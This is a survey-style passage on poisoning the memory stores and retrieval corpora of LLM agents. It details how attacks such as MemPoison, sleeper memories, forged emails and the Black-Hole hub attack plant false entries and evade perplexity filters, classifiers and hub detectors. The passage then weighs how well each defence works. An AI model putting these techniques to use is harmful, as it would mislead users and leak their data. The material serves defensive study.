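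Retrieval did not always lead to harm, however. Gowda's headline end-to-end rate for AgentPoison, 0.68, uses an estimated action rate. With the action rate measured for text replies, it would be 0.20. An agent with five tools took the harmful action more often, in 48% of cases (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%).

The low scores for the other two attacks call for more caution. Gowda built InjecMEM's 15 entries from eight general templates, whereas the original attack sends one message about a chosen topic. The MINJA entries carried the same instruction for every query, which may be less persuasive than reasoning that an agent copies from a worked example. MINJA's retrieval success also varied between stores, rising from 0.14 to 0.58 in one built partly from Natural Questions passages.

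Even when a single query is unlikely to retrieve a planted entry, the risk can add up over many queries because the entry stays in memory. If each query has an independent 14% chance of retrieving the entry, the chance of at least one retrieval in 15 queries is 1 − 0.86¹⁵, or about 90%. Gowda calculates that MINJA would reach that level within four sessions.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

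AgentPoison's retrieval success fell from 1.00 to 0.00 when Gowda ran it on Mem0, a memory system that has an LLM extract and reword facts before saving them. The attack depends on exact tokens, which the rewording destroys.

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a memory system can defeat AgentPoison in three ways. It may drop the trigger as irrelevant, save the trigger and the harmful claim as separate entries, or paraphrase the trigger so that it no longer matches the query. MINJA has a related weakness, because the system may store only fragments of the attack's reasoning. The paper presents an attack designed to overcome these problems.

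MemPoison puts the trigger and the harmful claim into one sentence in which each depends on the other, so that the system is likely to save them together. It also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, since LLMs tend to keep names unchanged when they reword a text. To do this, a separate model that recognises names scores the trigger, and its gradient produces a shortlist of replacement tokens. The attacker then chooses the replacement with the lowest weighted sum of two embedding losses:

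L_conc = (1/B) Σ_i ‖E(T_i) − μ‖²

L_iso = (1/(B·N)) Σ_i Σ_n max(0, δ − ‖E(T_i) − c_n‖)

Here T_i is one of B sample texts containing the trigger, μ is the average embedding of those texts, and c_n is again the centre of a cluster of clean memories. The first loss pulls the embeddings of the triggered texts together, as in AgentPoison. The second pushes them away from any clean centre closer than a margin δ. Unlike AgentPoison's uniqueness loss, it does not reward distance beyond that margin.

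Wang and colleagues tested three agents (personal, medical and financial), each with 2,000 clean entries and, by default, one planted entry in memory. The attacker could only talk to the agent, and Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to the same restriction. The table shows the share of triggered queries whose answer followed the planted claim, as a range across the three agents.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
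|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 0.43–0.72 | 0.06–0.45 | 0.92–0.99 |
| A-Mem | 0.06–0.31 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.89–0.90 |
| LangMem | 0.00–0.02 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Mem0 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.91–0.95 |

Each part of the design contributes to the attack. When Wang and colleagues kept the optimised trigger but only placed it next to the claim, retrieval on Mem0 fell to zero for all three agents. When they removed L_conc, the planted entry still got into memory but ranked first for only 24% to 56% of triggered queries, instead of 94% to 98%. Three-token triggers worked best because memory systems reworded longer ones more often.

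They also looked for the reason inside the encoder by comparing the attention weights in MiniLM's last layer for one query with and without the trigger. The trigger drew attention away from content words such as "red" and "light". This is consistent with the trigger dominating the embedding, but one query and one layer are weak evidence.

In a broader analysis of anisotropy, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine between 5,000 random pairs of texts in each of several encoders, then tested triggers optimised on one encoder against the others. Encoders that crowd their embeddings together tended to be easier to attack. Transfer worked well on the crowded E5 and less well on aMPNet, as in Ben-Tov and Sharif's results for corpus poisoning. Wang and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which they did not test, that crowding produces hubs, which are near neighbours of many queries.

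The choice of LLM can matter more than the encoder when the LLM also decides what to remember. On Hermes, an open-source agent, the attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models tested, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude was much better at refusing to save the planted claim than at ignoring it once saved. When a separate memory system saved the entries and Claude only answered, Claude followed the claim in 88% of cases.

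MemPoison still needs a later query to contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the trigger in a web page or document that the user asks the agent to summarise. The success rates count only queries that contain the trigger, so they understate how hard the attack is to carry out.

### Planting plausible memories

An attacker doesn't need a trigger if the false statement they store is one that future queries will retrieve anyway. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call their version of this attack sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document, web page or code repository that the assistant reads, and hides instructions in it that lead the assistant to save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a wish to have exported files uploaded to a given address. The invented fact stays in memory until the assistant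 retrieves it in a relevant conversation.

Pulipaka and colleagues wanted one set of instructions that would work with any false memory in any document. One LLM proposed wordings, a second explained why they had failed, and the first tried again. The researchers tested the final instructions on 700 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory. When the assistant controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of cases involving preferences and conversational behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For memories designed to change how an agent acts, the rates fell to 91.5% and 6.5% respectively.

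The attacker can also reword the false memory to make retrieval more likely. They write a set Q of queries that the user might plausibly ask, and look for the rewording m that maximises

(1/|Q|) Σ_{q ∈ Q} cos(E(m), E(q))

One LLM suggests the rewordings, and another checks that the meaning has not changed. The method raises the same average similarity as HotFlip attacks do, but every candidate is a normal sentence.

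Such memories rarely take effect when a query is unrelated to them. In the main tests, the system retrieved a planted memory for 90% to 98% of queries on a related subject but only 3% to 18% of queries on an unrelated one. A separate LLM chose the memories in these tests, so the figures don't directly measure an embedding search. Once the memory was in the prompt, it influenced 42% to 89% of related conversations, depending on the model and the kind of memory. With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded on 41% to 74% of related queries when it targeted conversational behaviour and 3% to 66% when it targeted agent actions. It succeeded on at most 5% of unrelated queries.

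Wang and colleagues' baseline, which planted the harmful claim without a trigger, shows the same limit. The memory systems saved the claim in at least 87% of attempts, but it never ranked first for a test query. Without a trigger, which can bring up a planted record whatever else the query is about, a plausible memory is retrieved only for queries on its own subject.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to personal assistants. In one of their examples, an email announces that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address and later sends the user's message for that colleague to the attacker.

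To make retrieval more likely, the attacker groups a public collection of emails by topic, finds the topic closest to the expected request, and rewords the message until its average cosine similarity with that topic passes a threshold. The attacker uses a different encoder from the assistants, so the method doesn't require knowing which encoder the victim runs.

Across five memory systems and four LLMs, the assistants saved about 98% of the poisoned messages, and the planted memories took effect about 60% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform messages before saving them, ever failed to store the attack. Unlike AgentPoison's trigger, a false address can still survive rewording because the attack depends on the address's meaning. The memories held only a simulated working week, so these results don't show how well the attack would work against months of correspondence.

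Dash and colleagues draw a related distinction between strong-signal and weak-signal attacks. Strong-signal text contains an explicit cue such as "remember" or "from now on". Weak-signal text looks like legitimate knowledge and includes invented facts that match the agent's own rules for what to save. Across both kinds, about half of attempts got the attacker's content into the memories of OpenClaw and Hermes.

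### Which entries stand out as vectors

AgentPoison and MemPoison both depend on triggered text occupying an unusual position in embedding space. Wang and colleagues embedded 2,000 clean memories with MiniLM and then made a triggered version of each. The triggered texts formed a compact cluster and were less similar to clean memories than clean memories were to one another. Comparing each new entry with the existing store should therefore reveal a detectable difference.

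The signal is weaker in a real store than in such a plot. An attacker who plants one entry adds only one point far from the rest, and a legitimate memory on a new subject could also be far from the rest. Gowda's MEMSAD detector instead compares entries with past queries, but those queries are unlikely to contain the trigger.

MINJA leaves much less evidence in the embedding vectors. The agents retrieve records by comparing the new query with stored ones, and by the end of the attack the stored query is an ordinary question about a patient. The malicious reasoning is in the other half of the record, which doesn't affect the vector used for the lookup. Dong and colleagues found planted and normal records so mixed together in embedding space that they dismissed simple similarity filters as a defence. Records from the early rounds, which still contain part of the attacker's note, may be easier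 to spot.

InjecMEM, sleeper memories and the poisoned emails also use text about the user's normal subjects. InjecMEM's list of topic words could make its entry close to unusually many queries on that topic. The other two may end up slightly closer to likely queries than an unedited memory would, because the attacker rewords them to match those queries. But a useful memory is also close to the queries it helps to answer. A genuine email announcing a colleague's new address would have almost the same embedding as the forged one.

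## What perplexity filters and classifiers catch and miss

An operator can check the wording of a passage without knowing anything about the encoder, so the check works even if a closed service computes the embeddings. It can run once, when the text enters the store. The simplest version is a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Operators can also train a classifier on examples of planted text, or ask an LLM whether a passage looks malicious. These methods work well against passages built by swapping tokens but poorly against passages written by an LLM.

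### Why a perplexity filter stops HotFlip

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

A perplexity of 30 means that each token was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 30 equally likely tokens. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. An attacker then replaces the third token with one that has a probability of 0.001. The fourth token no longer fits what comes before it, so its probability drops to 0.01. The perplexity is now about 30.

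HotFlip makes many such swaps without regard to grammar. Only a few tokens would read naturally at any given position, so the token it selects is usually unlikely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2 in *CPA-RAG*. Natural passages averaged 49, while PoisonedRAG's white-box passages, which use HotFlip, averaged 488. Filtering out high-perplexity text reduced the white-box attack's success rate to below 10% on every LLM they tested. The black-box passages, which only copy the question, averaged 63, much closer to natural text.

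Because perplexity is an average over tokens, normal text can hide a short run of nonsense. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each, followed by ten tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, have a combined perplexity of about 450. With 90 tokens of the same prose instead of ten, the combined perplexity is only about 37. This helps explain why Ben-Tov and Sharif could get past a filter by cutting their trigger to ten tokens.

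### Poison that an LLM writes

A passage written by an LLM can pass a perplexity filter without any extra disguise. CPA-RAG, the attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, uses several LLMs to write passages that support a false answer. The LLMs then rewrite each passage until its average similarity to the question across three open encoders is about as high as it would be with the question copied in front. The finished passages had slightly lower perplexity than natural text (43 on average) and fewer grammar and spelling errors. A perplexity filter changed the attack's success rate by at most five percentage points.

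Text with low perplexity can still read oddly to a person. Many of the CPA-RAG passages insert the user's question into the middle of a sentence. In one about microscopes, the question of where the slide goes interrupts an instruction on how to view it. GPT-2 may still assign this text a fairly low perplexity because its words are common and repeated.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested perplexity on DEJA, an attack with a different aim. DEJA tries to make an LLM give a fluent answer that commits to nothing, which they call a soft failure. Asked where the song "Hotel California" came from, the LLM might discuss the song at length and then say that sources disagree. The planted document starts with the question, continues with a passage of relevant vocabulary, and ends with text that invents a conflict or uncertainty. An LLM revises that last part over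 up to ten rounds, while a second LLM scores how useful the resulting answers are. With Contriever as the encoder and Llama-2-7B writing the answers, the attack caused soft failures on 96.7% of the Natural Questions queries tested.

They then used Llama-2-7B to compute the perplexity of the planted passages and of clean passages the retriever had returned. After removing duplicates, they had 477 to 495 clean passages and 236 to 275 planted ones per dataset.

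| Dataset | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, planted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The spread of the scores matters more here than the means. On Natural Questions, the planted passages had a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 101.1 for the clean passages. An AUROC of 0.548 means a clean passage scores above a planted one in about 45% of pairs. Since the planted scores are so close together, a threshold in the middle of them would catch about half of the planted passages and also flag roughly 45% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would soon leave only clean passages above it, such as oddly formatted or badly written ones.

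HotpotQA has the best AUROC of the three even though its clean and planted passages have almost equal mean scores. This can happen if most clean passages score a little below the planted ones while a few score far above them. A strict filter would again remove those few first.

On FiQA, the poison is more fluent than the real text, much of which is informal writing about money. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that poison was also more fluent than real text in fact-checking. The attacker tries to make a fact-checking LLM reverse its verdict on a claim, even when the retriever also returns good evidence. The attacker searches the web for evidence the victim might see, and another LLM writes a short passage meant to outweigh it. If the passage doesn't change a stand-in fact-checker's verdict, the LLM tries again. Against GPT-4o, one planted passage among ten retrieved ones reversed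 between 21% and 48% of verdicts, depending on the dataset.

The perplexity test used 100 claims per dataset, each with one planted passage mixed in with the nine most relevant clean ones. The filter had an AUROC of 0.23, flagging more than 60% of the clean passages and fewer than 20% of the planted ones. The exact AUROC is hard to interpret because the paper names the tokenizer but not the language model that supplied the probabilities.

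An AUROC well below 0.5 is still useful because a defender can reverse the rule. Flagging unusually low perplexity instead would turn 0.23 into 0.77, and DEJA's 0.197 on FiQA into 0.80. But the same reversed rule would get 0.45 on Natural Questions and 0.24 on HotpotQA, so the defender would have to know in advance whether poisoned passages have higher or lower perplexity than legitimate ones. The reversed rule mostly flags text that is easy for a language model to predict, which includes much of what LLMs write. That makes it a poor choice for agent memory, where an LLM also writes many of the legitimate entries.

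The newest of these attacks, *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker who can plant one document but knows neither the users' questions nor the system's models. An LLM generates questions that different kinds of readers might ask and works them into a long document, then revises it using feedback from an open encoder and an LLM judge. On a set of biomedical questions, the retriever placed the planted document in the top five for 75.7% of queries, and the system's LLM repeated the false claim in 78.3% of those cases, or 59% of all queries. The median log-perplexity of the planted documents was about 1.0, the same as for clean ones, while documents from GCG, a gradient-based attack, had a median near 5.0.

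### Repeating the text

Attackers can also lower the perplexity while keeping their unnatural tokens. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) puts a short string of optimised tokens in front of a malicious instruction so that the retriever returns it. The search uses only the vectors an embedding service returns, not gradients. It samples many token strings, keeps the ones that bring the text closest to the target question, and samples more like those. Ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval in most tests, for as little as $0.21 per question with an OpenAI encoder.

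The attack also worked on agents that search a real collection of company emails. When the planted email contained the tokens, the question and the instruction, a group of GPT-4o agents ran the attacker's code and leaked private login keys in 80% of trials.

The planted text had a higher perplexity than clean documents. But when Chang and colleagues repeated the text, its perplexity fell below that of clean documents, and the retriever still returned it. A language model that has just read a passage can predict a second copy almost word for word, however strange the first copy was. If the model predicted every later copy perfectly, r copies of a text with perplexity P would have a perplexity of P^(1/r), so four copies of a text with a perplexity of 400 would have a perplexity of about 4.5.

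A defender could easily counter this trick by deleting repeated passages before computing the perplexity, or by scoring the text in short windows and using the highest value. The first copy would then stand out again. Windows are less useful if the attacker spreads the tokens out, because an isolated unlikely token is much harder to tell from a rare name or a typing error than ten in a row. Chang and colleagues scattered their optimised tokens at random through the malicious text, and with five of the encoders they tested, the retriever still returned it in the top five for more than 80% of queries. With OpenAI's encoder, it did so for only 6%.

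A stricter filter might therefore still catch token-based attacks that use repetition to get past the simple one. It would not catch DEJA or MIRAGE, whose text has no unnatural tokens. This makes perplexity a weak baseline, including in Kim and colleagues' comparison with GMTP.

### Classifiers and LLM judges

A classifier can use more than the predictability of the words. Chen, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to separate planted documents from clean ones and reported how many planted documents it caught from each attack. In this table, "corpus poisoning" is Zhong and colleagues' attack, "PoisonedRAG" is the black-box version of that attack, and "prompt injection" means a document with an explicit instruction to the LLM. PARADOX is an earlier attack that uses an LLM to write false passages.

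| Attack | Planted documents caught |
|---|---|
| GCG | 100% |
| Corpus poisoning | 86.4% |
| Prompt injection | 27.6% |
| MIRAGE | 2.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 1.1% |
| PARADOX | 0.6% |

GPT-4o mini never flagged a clean document in these tests, but on MIRAGE it also called nearly all the poisoned documents clean. Chen, He and colleagues liken its 51.3% accuracy there to random guessing, though a random guesser would have flagged half of the poisoned documents and half of the clean ones. A more suspicious prompt might have caught more poison while raising some false alarms. How much more is unclear, because a yes-or-no answer gives the defender no threshold to adjust.

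The 1.1% for PoisonedRAG is surprising because its passages open with a copy of the expected question. A rule that compares the start of each passage with recent queries might well catch many of them. When asked in general terms to spot malicious text, the model evidently doesn't treat an opening question as suspicious, and many legitimate web pages also open with one.

Paraphrasing the retrieved documents with GPT-4o mini before the answering model read them didn't help much either. It lowered MIRAGE's success after retrieval from 78.3% to 74.4%. Paraphrasing keeps a document's meaning, including the false claim.

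Small classifiers trained for a related task can fail just as badly. Wu and colleagues tried FakeWatch, a fake-news detector trained on articles from reputable outlets and on stories that fact-checkers had flagged. Without training it further, they tested it on 500 planted and 500 clean passages per dataset. It labelled nearly all the planted passages as real news. In one of them, attributed to Reuters, a film studio admits to digitally placing Leonardo DiCaprio's face on another actor. The story is absurd to anyone who knows the film, but it is written like a news report. FakeWatch may have learned to recognise style more than truth.

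Classifiers trained on the attacks themselves work better, as long as the attacks stay the same. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, describe earlier experiments in which classifiers detected the manipulations they had been trained on but did worse on methods missing from the training data, which an attacker is free to use. In their own tests of defences, including passage classifiers, retrained encoders and more cautious prompts for LLM judges, greater resistance to attack often made search less effective, and the defences sometimes penalised legitimate documents.

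Tamber and Lin also show why an LLM that judges relevance is a poor safety filter. They asked GPT-4o to rate how well passages answered a query, from 0 to 3. It caught random passages that opened with a copy of the query, giving none of them a 2 or 3. But when they put an unrelated sentence at the start of relevant passages, it still gave 97.9% of them a 2 or 3. Those ratings are reasonable because the rest of each passage answers the query, but they mean an attacker can deliver a short message inside a relevant passage.

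LLMs can resist poisoning better if they compare passages with one another. Wu and colleagues tested this on the harder case of five planted passages per claim, with ten passages retrieved. One defence asked the LLM for a verdict on each passage separately and took a majority vote. This raised the attack's success rate on general-knowledge claims from 63% to 93%. In another defence, the LLM wrote a passage from its own knowledge, sorted all the passages into groups that agreed, and chose the answer it was most confident in. This lowered the attack's success rate from 63% to 33% on general-knowledge claims, but only from 82% to 62% on scientific ones. The method presumably works best where the LLM already knows the answer.

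That is a serious limit for agent memory, because an LLM may be able to check who runs OpenAI from its training, but not whether a user's colleague has changed address. A forged email and a genuine one can contain the same words, so a classifier that reads only the words can't separate them. It would also need the sender's identity or an earlier record to compare with the email.

Detection also depends on when the scanner runs. In the sleeper attack by Pulipaka and colleagues, a scanner has a chance to find the hidden instructions only if it checks the document before the memory is written, because the finished memory looks like an ordinary statement about the user.

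The LLM that selects what an agent saves to memory is already a kind of text classifier. In the MemPoison and sleeper-memory tests, models differed greatly in how much planted text they rejected, so using a strong general model does not by itself ensure that planted text is kept out.

### Watching the model that answers

Other detectors examine what happens inside the LLM when it reads the retrieved passages. They look for signs that the planted text has changed the answer, so the text doesn't need to look odd.

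*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector on the LLM's hidden activations, which form different patterns for correct answers and for the attacker's answers. The detector caught about 98% of poisoned answers with a false positive rate close to 1%.

This result is much better than any text filter achieved on fluent poison, but *RevPRAG* flags answers rather than passages, so its false positive rate applies to each question a user asks. At 1%, an assistant that handles 10,000 clean questions a day would raise 100 false alarms a day. A flagged answer also doesn't show the operator which passage to delete. And because the detector is trained on examples of poisoned answers, it might miss a soft-failure attack such as DEJA, which produces vague answers instead of false ones.

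*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, ICML 2026) looks more closely at individual passages. It starts from the idea that a few planted passages can control an answer only if the LLM relies on them far more than on the others. Attention weights give a rough measure of this reliance, because they determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model produces the next one. The method adds up the attention each passage receives and compares the totals. A passage that gets 60% of the attention while four others get 10% each is suspect.

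The filter improved accuracy under attack by up to about 20% over earlier defences. Choudhary and colleagues then designed attacks that limit the planted passage's share of attention, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time. An attacker who knows about the filter can thus evade it fairly often, though doing so seems to weaken the attack. The filter can also mistake an honest passage for a planted one, because a good LLM should focus its attention on a passage if it is the only one retrieved that contains the answer.

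Both methods need access to the answering LLM's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. They also run only after retrieval, when the planted text is already in the prompt. In an agent, that text may have been in memory for weeks by then. A detector that uses the encoder's features could check each entry as it arrives. It needs only the embedding model, which is often small and public even when the LLM is large and closed.

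An encoder-based detector is worth adding only if it catches poisoned text that reads normally. Catching HotFlip passages proves little, since GPT-4o mini caught 86.4% of them with no false alarms. It caught only 2.6% of MIRAGE documents, also with no false alarms. An encoder-based detector that caught half of the MIRAGE documents would be a large improvement, if its false positive rate stayed low enough for a store in which nearly every entry is clean.

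## Outlier and hub tests on passage vectors, and the coordinated attack that defeats them

The simplest encoder-based detectors use only the encoder's output vector. They add little computation because the system already computes these vectors for retrieval. A defender can test whether a passage's vector lies unusually far from the clean ones, or whether it is a near neighbour of unusually many queries. Both tests catch some planted passages, but an attacker can evade both by planting several passages that each look ordinary and whose vectors together surround one question's vector.

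### Distance from the clean passages

Clean vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so ordinary distance from their average is a poor measure of how unusual a passage is. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the average clean vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the clean vectors vary in each direction, the distance of a vector x is

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

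Suppose the clean vectors have a standard deviation of 0.20 along the first axis and 0.02 along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated. A passage 0.30 from the average along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. A passage only 0.10 from the average along the second axis has a distance of 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, so it is much more suspicious.

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why some poison should stand out on such a measure. They appended unrelated text, such as a fake patient's personal details, to medical exam and research questions, then added the results to medical corpora. Across 225 combinations of corpus, encoder, question set and planted text, the retriever usually returned the planted document among its top two results. When GPT-4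 reworded the questions, in most cases the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

They attribute this to what they call orthogonal augmentation. If the appended text's vector is roughly at right angles to the question's, adding the text moves the document's vector at right angles to the question, which leaves their dot product unchanged. For example, if the question and document both start at (1, 0), a shift of (0, 0.5) moves the document to (1, 0.5), and the dot product is still 1.

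The clean passages that the retriever returned tended to lie nearly at right angles to the question. The planted document stays near the question, so it is also nearly at right angles to the clean passages. A distance fitted to the clean passages reveals this difference, but vector length and ordinary distance don't. Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection of their own attack and of PoisonedRAG.

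This separation depends on clean passages having vectors unlike those of questions. That is true of medical textbooks but not of some agent memories. The agents that MINJA attacks look up each record by a stored query, so clean and planted vectors both come from questions, and the separation should mostly disappear.

A related detector called DRS, which Xian and others described in a separate manuscript, concentrates on the directions in which clean vectors vary least. If the clean vectors have variance λᵢ along direction vᵢ, the squared Mahalanobis distance can be written as

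d(x)² = Σᵢ ( vᵢ · (x − μ) )² / λᵢ

A shift along a direction with a small λᵢ adds a lot to the total. DRS looks for shifts of this kind.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reran DRS on four corpora poisoned with PoisonedRAG. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of held-out clean passages, which should give a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 10.3%. A system that retrieves ten passages per question would therefore raise about one false alarm per question instead of one every ten questions. A perplexity filter with the same target rate flagged only 0.3% of clean passages, but it took 503 milliseconds per query, compared with 0.4 for DRS.

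One likely reason for the false alarms is that low-variance directions are hard to estimate from a limited sample. Clean passages outside the sample may vary a good deal in directions where the sample barely varies.

Mahalanobis scoring also does worse on fluent poison. In Qian's *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the attack starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for the target question. A search changes several tokens at a time to keep the passage close to the question, rejecting any version with a perplexity above 50. Llama-2-7B then adds a sentence that makes the false claim in the passage's own style. One planted document per question reached the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries, and the answering model endorsed the false claim for 57.5%. With the added sentence but no token search, the document reached the top ten for only 38.2%.

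Qian compared how many planted documents three detectors caught:

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues' attack | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Mahalanobis scoring | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

Mahalanobis scoring caught more passages from the two fluent attacks than either text filter, but the comparison doesn't include false positive rates. The vectors might make some evidence easier to find, or Mahalanobis scoring might just flag more passages overall. The perplexity filter's threshold is just above the 95th percentile for clean Natural Questions passages, so it should flag about 5% of them. If Mahalanobis scoring flagged 30% of clean passages, catching 31.6% of the poisoned ones would be barely better than flagging passages at random.

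### Hubs and the Black-Hole attack

An attacker who wants to affect many questions at once needs a hub, a vector that is a near neighbour of unusually many queries. A few hubs occur naturally in high-dimensional spaces, and an attacker can also create them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, do so without any token search. Their Black-Hole attack groups the stored vectors into clusters and plants new vectors at the clusters' centres. To see why this works, take two vectors x and y drawn independently from a cluster with centre c and total variance m. On average,

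‖x − c‖² = m and ‖x − y‖² = 2m

The centre is therefore about √2 times closer to x than a typical neighbour is. In two or three dimensions, some neighbour is usually closer still. In hundreds of dimensions, distances vary little around their average, so often none is. Real clusters also have almost no vectors near their centres, so a vector planted there has little competition for nearest neighbour. In simulations with normally distributed data, the centre was almost never a point's nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions it could be the nearest neighbour of every point.

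Li and colleagues split each collection into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors equal to 1% of the collection. With exact search, at least one planted vector reached the top ten for 90% to 94% of HotpotQA queries, 70% to 80% of Natural Questions queries and 46% to 72% of MS MARCO queries, depending on the encoder. One percent of MS MARCO is about 88,000 vectors, far more than in earlier attacks such as GASLITE, which used at most 100 passages.

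The attacker must also be able to write vectors directly, for example by uploading a public dataset with precomputed embeddings for others to import. An operator who computes the embeddings from the text avoids this form of the attack, because doing so replaces each planted vector with the true embedding of its text.

Because hubs appear in so many results, a defender can find them by counting how often each vector is retrieved. Li and colleagues used a sample of about 0.1% of the stored vectors as test queries and counted how many of these queries retrieved each vector. They then removed every vector whose count was more than twice the median among vectors retrieved at least once. On HotpotQA with Contriever, this cut the share of planted passages in the top-ten results from 77% to 7%.

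The filter failed against vectors planted at the centres of clusters of public search queries instead of stored passages. On HotpotQA, the planted share fell only from 93% to 92%. Questions and passages occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so test queries sampled from the passages rarely retrieve a vector planted among the questions. The best of three methods that transform all the vectors to reduce hubness lowered the planted share to between 2% and 12%, but it also lowered recall in the top ten results to between 59% and 77%.

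### Cisco's hub detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that combines several tests. The main test calculates each item's hub rate, the share of test queries that retrieve it, giving more weight to high ranks. It then measures how far that rate is from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD).

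The mean and standard deviation work badly here because one strong hub inflates both. Suppose five passages have hub rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%. The mean is 9.6% and the standard deviation is 15.2%, so the last passage is only two standard deviations above the mean. The median is 2% and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1%, so the same passage is 38 MADs above the median.

Another test measures how widely an item's queries spread across subjects. The scanner groups the test queries into C clusters, finds the share p_c of the item's retrievals that come from each cluster, and computes the normalised entropy:

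s = −Σ_c p_c log p_c / log C

A score of 0 means all the retrievals come from one cluster, and 1 means they are spread evenly across all clusters. Hubs built to attract every kind of query scored 0.92, while hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06.

Habler and colleagues measured detection by alert budget, the share of items an operator is willing to review. They planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, the scanner found nine of the ten hubs (the 90% recall reported in the abstract), and with 20 items it found all ten. In a collection of financial text, its top five results were the five planted hubs. The planted hubs were vectors optimised directly by gradient, so an attacker limited to real text might only produce weaker hubs.

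Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. Habler and colleagues put 10 of them in a collection with 15 harmless hubs that attracted queries of all kinds. The scan had an AUROC of 0.995, but the harmless hubs filled the alert budget, so recall was 0%. Recall rose to 100% when the scan used only queries on the targeted subject, but an operator would have to repeat the scan for every subject an attacker might choose.

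They also scanned a million clean MS MARCO passages. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the other collections scored between 13 and 17. They did not test attackers who adapt to the scanner. The test queries in their main experiments were stored items and cluster centres, so the scanner might share the other filter's weakness to vectors planted among real users' questions. The scanner can also use real queries if the operator has them.

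### Ten ordinary documents around one question

An attack on a single question doesn't need a hub. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, attacked an admission gate, which checks each document before it enters the store. The gate keeps a fixed set of n reference queries, called sentinels. For each sentinel qᵢ, it records the similarity τᵢ that a document needs to enter the top ten results. The hub rate of a new document d is the share of sentinels whose results it would enter:

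h(d) = (1/n) · |{ i : cos(E(d), qᵢ) > τᵢ }|

The gate rejects d if h(d) reaches a threshold set to reject 1% of clean documents. Pathak and Sharma used the encoder BGE-large, 100,000 documents from four public collections, and 5,570 sentinels. They assumed the attacker knows the encoder, the sentinels, and the threshold.

The most direct attack on a question is a document with the same vector. The gate admitted such a document for 50.6% of questions, and more often for questions on unusual subjects with few sentinels nearby. For the other questions, the attacker can get the document admitted by moving its vector slightly away from the average query. After the median shift needed, the vector still had a cosine similarity of 0.986 with the question.

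Each document can fill only one place in the results, so to fill the top ten the attacker plants ten documents whose vectors lie in a narrow cone around the question's vector. Each has a cosine similarity to the question of about 0.98, when about 0.68 was enough to enter the top ten. The planted documents took 9.96 of the ten places on average, and 9.9 in a test with HNSW, a fast approximate search method that many vector databases use.

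Those documents were vectors without text. Pathak and Sharma also wrote fluent documents that repeated the question's terms and added the claim that the correct answer was a made-up code, ZQX-77341. All ten passed the gate and took all ten places in the retrieved results. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 88% of the targeted questions with the code, and never did so without the planted documents. The prompt contained no genuine passage that could contradict the claim, so a majority vote across the retrieved passages would not help.

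The gate examines documents one at a time, but documents that arrive together can also be compared. Pathak and Sharma first measured how similar the documents in a batch were to one another. With the threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate uploads on a single topic, this test caught every narrow cone. The attacker can respond by widening the cone, which makes the documents less similar to one another, though each can still have a cosine of about 0.92 with the question.

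They then added a second test, which checks whether documents in a batch would appear in the results of the same sentinels. Together the tests reduced the attacker's share from all ten places to 4.5. Allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 10% did not lower it further. When they rebuilt the set-up for five encoders, the planted documents that escaped detection took between 7.6 and 9.3 places. E5 did worst, even though its gate admitted only 9% of single documents placed exactly on the question.

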